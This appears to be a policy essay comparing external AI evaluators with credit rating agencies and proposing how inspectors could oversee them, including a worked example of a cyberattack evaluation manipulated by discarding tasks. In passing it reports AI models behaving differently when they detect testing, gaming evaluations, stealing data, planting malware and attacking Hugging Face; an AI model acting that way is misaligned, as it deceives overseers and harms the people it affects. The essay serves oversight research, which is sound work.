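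Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verifiers, prefers to compare AI evaluators with financial auditors. Its paper *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls financial auditing "perhaps the closest analogy" because auditors have shared accounting standards, licences and an oversight board. The comparison suits Fathom's cause because it suggests that private verification can become a trusted profession.

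An AI evaluator resembles an auditor when it checks whether a developer kept its safety commitments, because it compares conduct with a stated rule. When it judges whether a model could cause serious harm, it makes a forecast under uncertainty, as a rating agency does. The record of rating agencies is more relevant to these forecasts, which are also harder to inspect than the compliance checks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He adds that METR has too few staff and, by its own account, strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In the credit rating system, METR's position is closer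 to Moody's than to the SEC's.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and financial securities. Public bodies did more of the work themselves when information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and mistakes could seriously harm outsiders. The study therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave other audits to private firms under public oversight. It describes what governments usually do but did not measure which systems worked best, so it is weaker evidence for what they should do.

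### How the two cases differ

| | Rating agencies | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Mostly from the borrowers they rate | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, while Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI |
| Access | Can rate many borrowers from public accounts | Need permission to test an unreleased model |
| Clients | Many, though a few banks dominate some markets | A handful of frontier developers |
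| Outcomes | Defaults eventually test the ratings | Many mistakes may never come to light |
| Methods | Published, with decades of data | New and easy to game |
| Speed | Debt usually lasts for years | Developers release models weeks apart |

Banning fees would remove only part of the pressure on an AI evaluator, because an evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who may test their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

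The small number of clients makes this pressure worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an evaluator earned all its revenue equally from four developers, each would provide 25%. It would need at least eleven clients to stay below the SEC's 10% limit, and there may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire it.

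Mistakes are also harder to observe. Suppose an evaluator clears 20 models a year and misses a dangerous ability in two of them. If one miss in ten leads to an incident that somebody traces to the model, the public will learn of a mistake about once every five years. Needless warnings are even harder to identify. If an evaluator warns of a danger, the developer adds safeguards, and no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

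Even actual harm may go unnoticed. Fortune (2026) describes one incident in which AI models stole data and another in which they planted malware. Nobody detected either at the time, and the public learned of them only because the companies disclosed them.

AI evaluation methods are also immature. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that good tests are hard to build and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Bonds do not change in response to being analysed, although rating agencies have a related problem when issuers manipulate their data.

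The SEC reports on conduct one to two years after it occurs. At that pace, inspectors would report on the evaluation of an AI model long after its developer had replaced the model. Even testing just before release may be too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

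### A worked example

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a new model could help with cyberattacks. The evaluator has 20 staff and four clients, and must finish in the ten working days before the release. Its published methodology uses 200 hacking tasks and classifies a model as dangerous if it solves more than 20% of them.

The model solves 44 of the 200 tasks, or 22%. The lead tester, who is also negotiating next year's contract with the developer, then discards 20 tasks as faulty. The model had solved 12 of them, so its score falls to 32 out of 180, or 17.8%, and the evaluator reports that the score is below the threshold. Nobody has noticed that the test setup was also too weak. With better tools and more attempts, the model would have solved 70 of the 200 tasks, or 35%.

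The table applies the SEC's eight review areas to this evaluator, with some further faults added for illustration.

| Area | A fault that inspection would probably catch | A fault that it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | The file gives no reason for discarding the 20 tasks | The test setup was too weak |
| Conflicts of interest | The lead tester was negotiating the contract | The evaluator feared losing access to the next model |
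| Ethics policies | A tester owned shares in the developer | A tester was close friends with the developer's staff |
| Supervisory controls | Nobody checked the final score | A second tester checked it but shared the first one's mistaken assumptions |
| Governance | The board never discussed the evaluator's dependence on four clients | The board discussed it but was too timid to act |
| Compliance officer | The officer objected to the discarded tasks and managers ignored the objection | Nobody told the officer about them |
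| Complaints | Managers ignored a tester's written complaint about the deadline | Outsiders never saw the results, so they could not complain |
| Former employees | A tester joined the developer and nobody reviewed the tester's earlier work | A tester softened a report in the hope of a job offer that never came |

The discarded tasks would be the most valuable finding, because restoring them puts the model back above the threshold. But if the methodology let testers discard "unsuitable" tasks, and the lead tester had written a plausible reason for each one, the file might still pass inspection. Requiring testers to identify faulty tasks before they see the results would close this gap.

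Even the corrected score of 22% is far below the 35% that a better test would have produced. If the law barred inspectors from judging methods, as it bars the SEC, they could not object to the weak setup. The evaluator could also have published a 25% threshold from the start, and the model would have passed with no tasks discarded.

Inspectors might not be able to obtain the file. Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so important records may stay with OpenAI. An inspector of AI evaluators would need the power to demand records from developers as well as evaluators, as ESMA can from the companies that agencies rate.

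Inspectors should also check security, which is not a separate area on the SEC's list. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. It also disclosed that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A similar lapse at an evaluator with access to unreleased models could do much more damage.

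### Design choices and their costs

**Named findings.** Developers, insurers and governments that rely on an evaluator need to know about its faults, so anonymous findings like the SEC's would be of little use to them. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain with so few evaluators. But if every finding named the evaluator, evaluators might stop volunteering the kind of information that METR disclosed about its security. An inspector could instead name only the evaluators that fail to fix a known fault by a deadline. That deadline would have to be months, since a fault left open for two years could affect tests of many generations of models.

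**Power to judge methods.** The worked example shows why inspectors need the power to question a weak test. But if inspectors preferred one test, evaluators might all adopt it, and developers might train their models to pass it. Inspectors could avoid prescribing a method by measuring how well each evaluator finds known problems. For example, a developer could train models with hidden flaws, and the inspector could give those models to evaluators without revealing the flaws.

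Testing evaluators with planted flaws would partly make up for the lack of observable outcomes, but it would be expensive and imprecise. If an evaluator found 15 of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Evaluators might also become good at finding planted flaws while still missing those that arise naturally.

**Published rates of breach.** An inspector of AI evaluators could publish the breach rates that the SEC does not, and could base them on every file, because each evaluator does relatively few evaluations. But rates based on so few evaluations would be imprecise. If an evaluator completed 12 evaluations in a year and inspectors found no breach, the underlying rate of detectable breaches could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. For a more precise estimate, inspectors would need several years of results, during which the methods would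 change. They would also need to publish the figures without revealing developers' secrets.

**Penalties could cover both leniency and needless alarm.** An evaluator penalized only for missing dangers will exaggerate risks, just as one-sided penalties can make a rating agency too harsh. Developers and the public may then ignore its warnings. But an inspector can rarely prove that a warning was needless, and heavy fines might drive away nonprofits that evaluate AI systems unpaid.

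One solution is to ask evaluators for a probability and score it against a later, stronger test of the same model:

Penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the later test finds the dangerous ability and 0 if it does not. An evaluator minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. For example, if it believes the chance is 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 30%, 0.25 if it reports 10%, and 0.30 if it reports 60%.

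The formula works less well for rare disasters. An evaluator that believes the chance is 1% but reports 0.1% would raise its expected penalty by less than 0.0001, even though it has understated the danger tenfold. The later test can also be wrong, and somebody has to preserve the old model and pay for the work.

**Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator.** *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* proposes early access for auditors whom the developer does not select, and Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. This would protect an evaluator that reported problems from losing its next assignment, much as assigned ratings would protect a rating agency. Developers could pay into a common fund, as rating agencies pay for ESMA's supervision. But whoever assigned the work would need to know which evaluators were good, and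 might favour those that agreed with the government. Giving more evaluators access to unreleased models would also increase the risk of leaks.

LawAI suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessment of a developer. An insurer that must pay for an accident has more reason to want an accurate assessment than a life insurer that uses a high rating to reduce its required capital. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay, so insurers would have less reason to care about the most extreme risks.

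An annual examination could cover an evaluator's governance and finances, but inspectors would have to review important model tests within weeks for their findings to affect release decisions. That would require enough staff who understand the tests. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, whereas the SEC's credit ratings office probably had about 33 in September 2025. Governments would have to compete for these people with the developers and evaluators they were meant to inspect.
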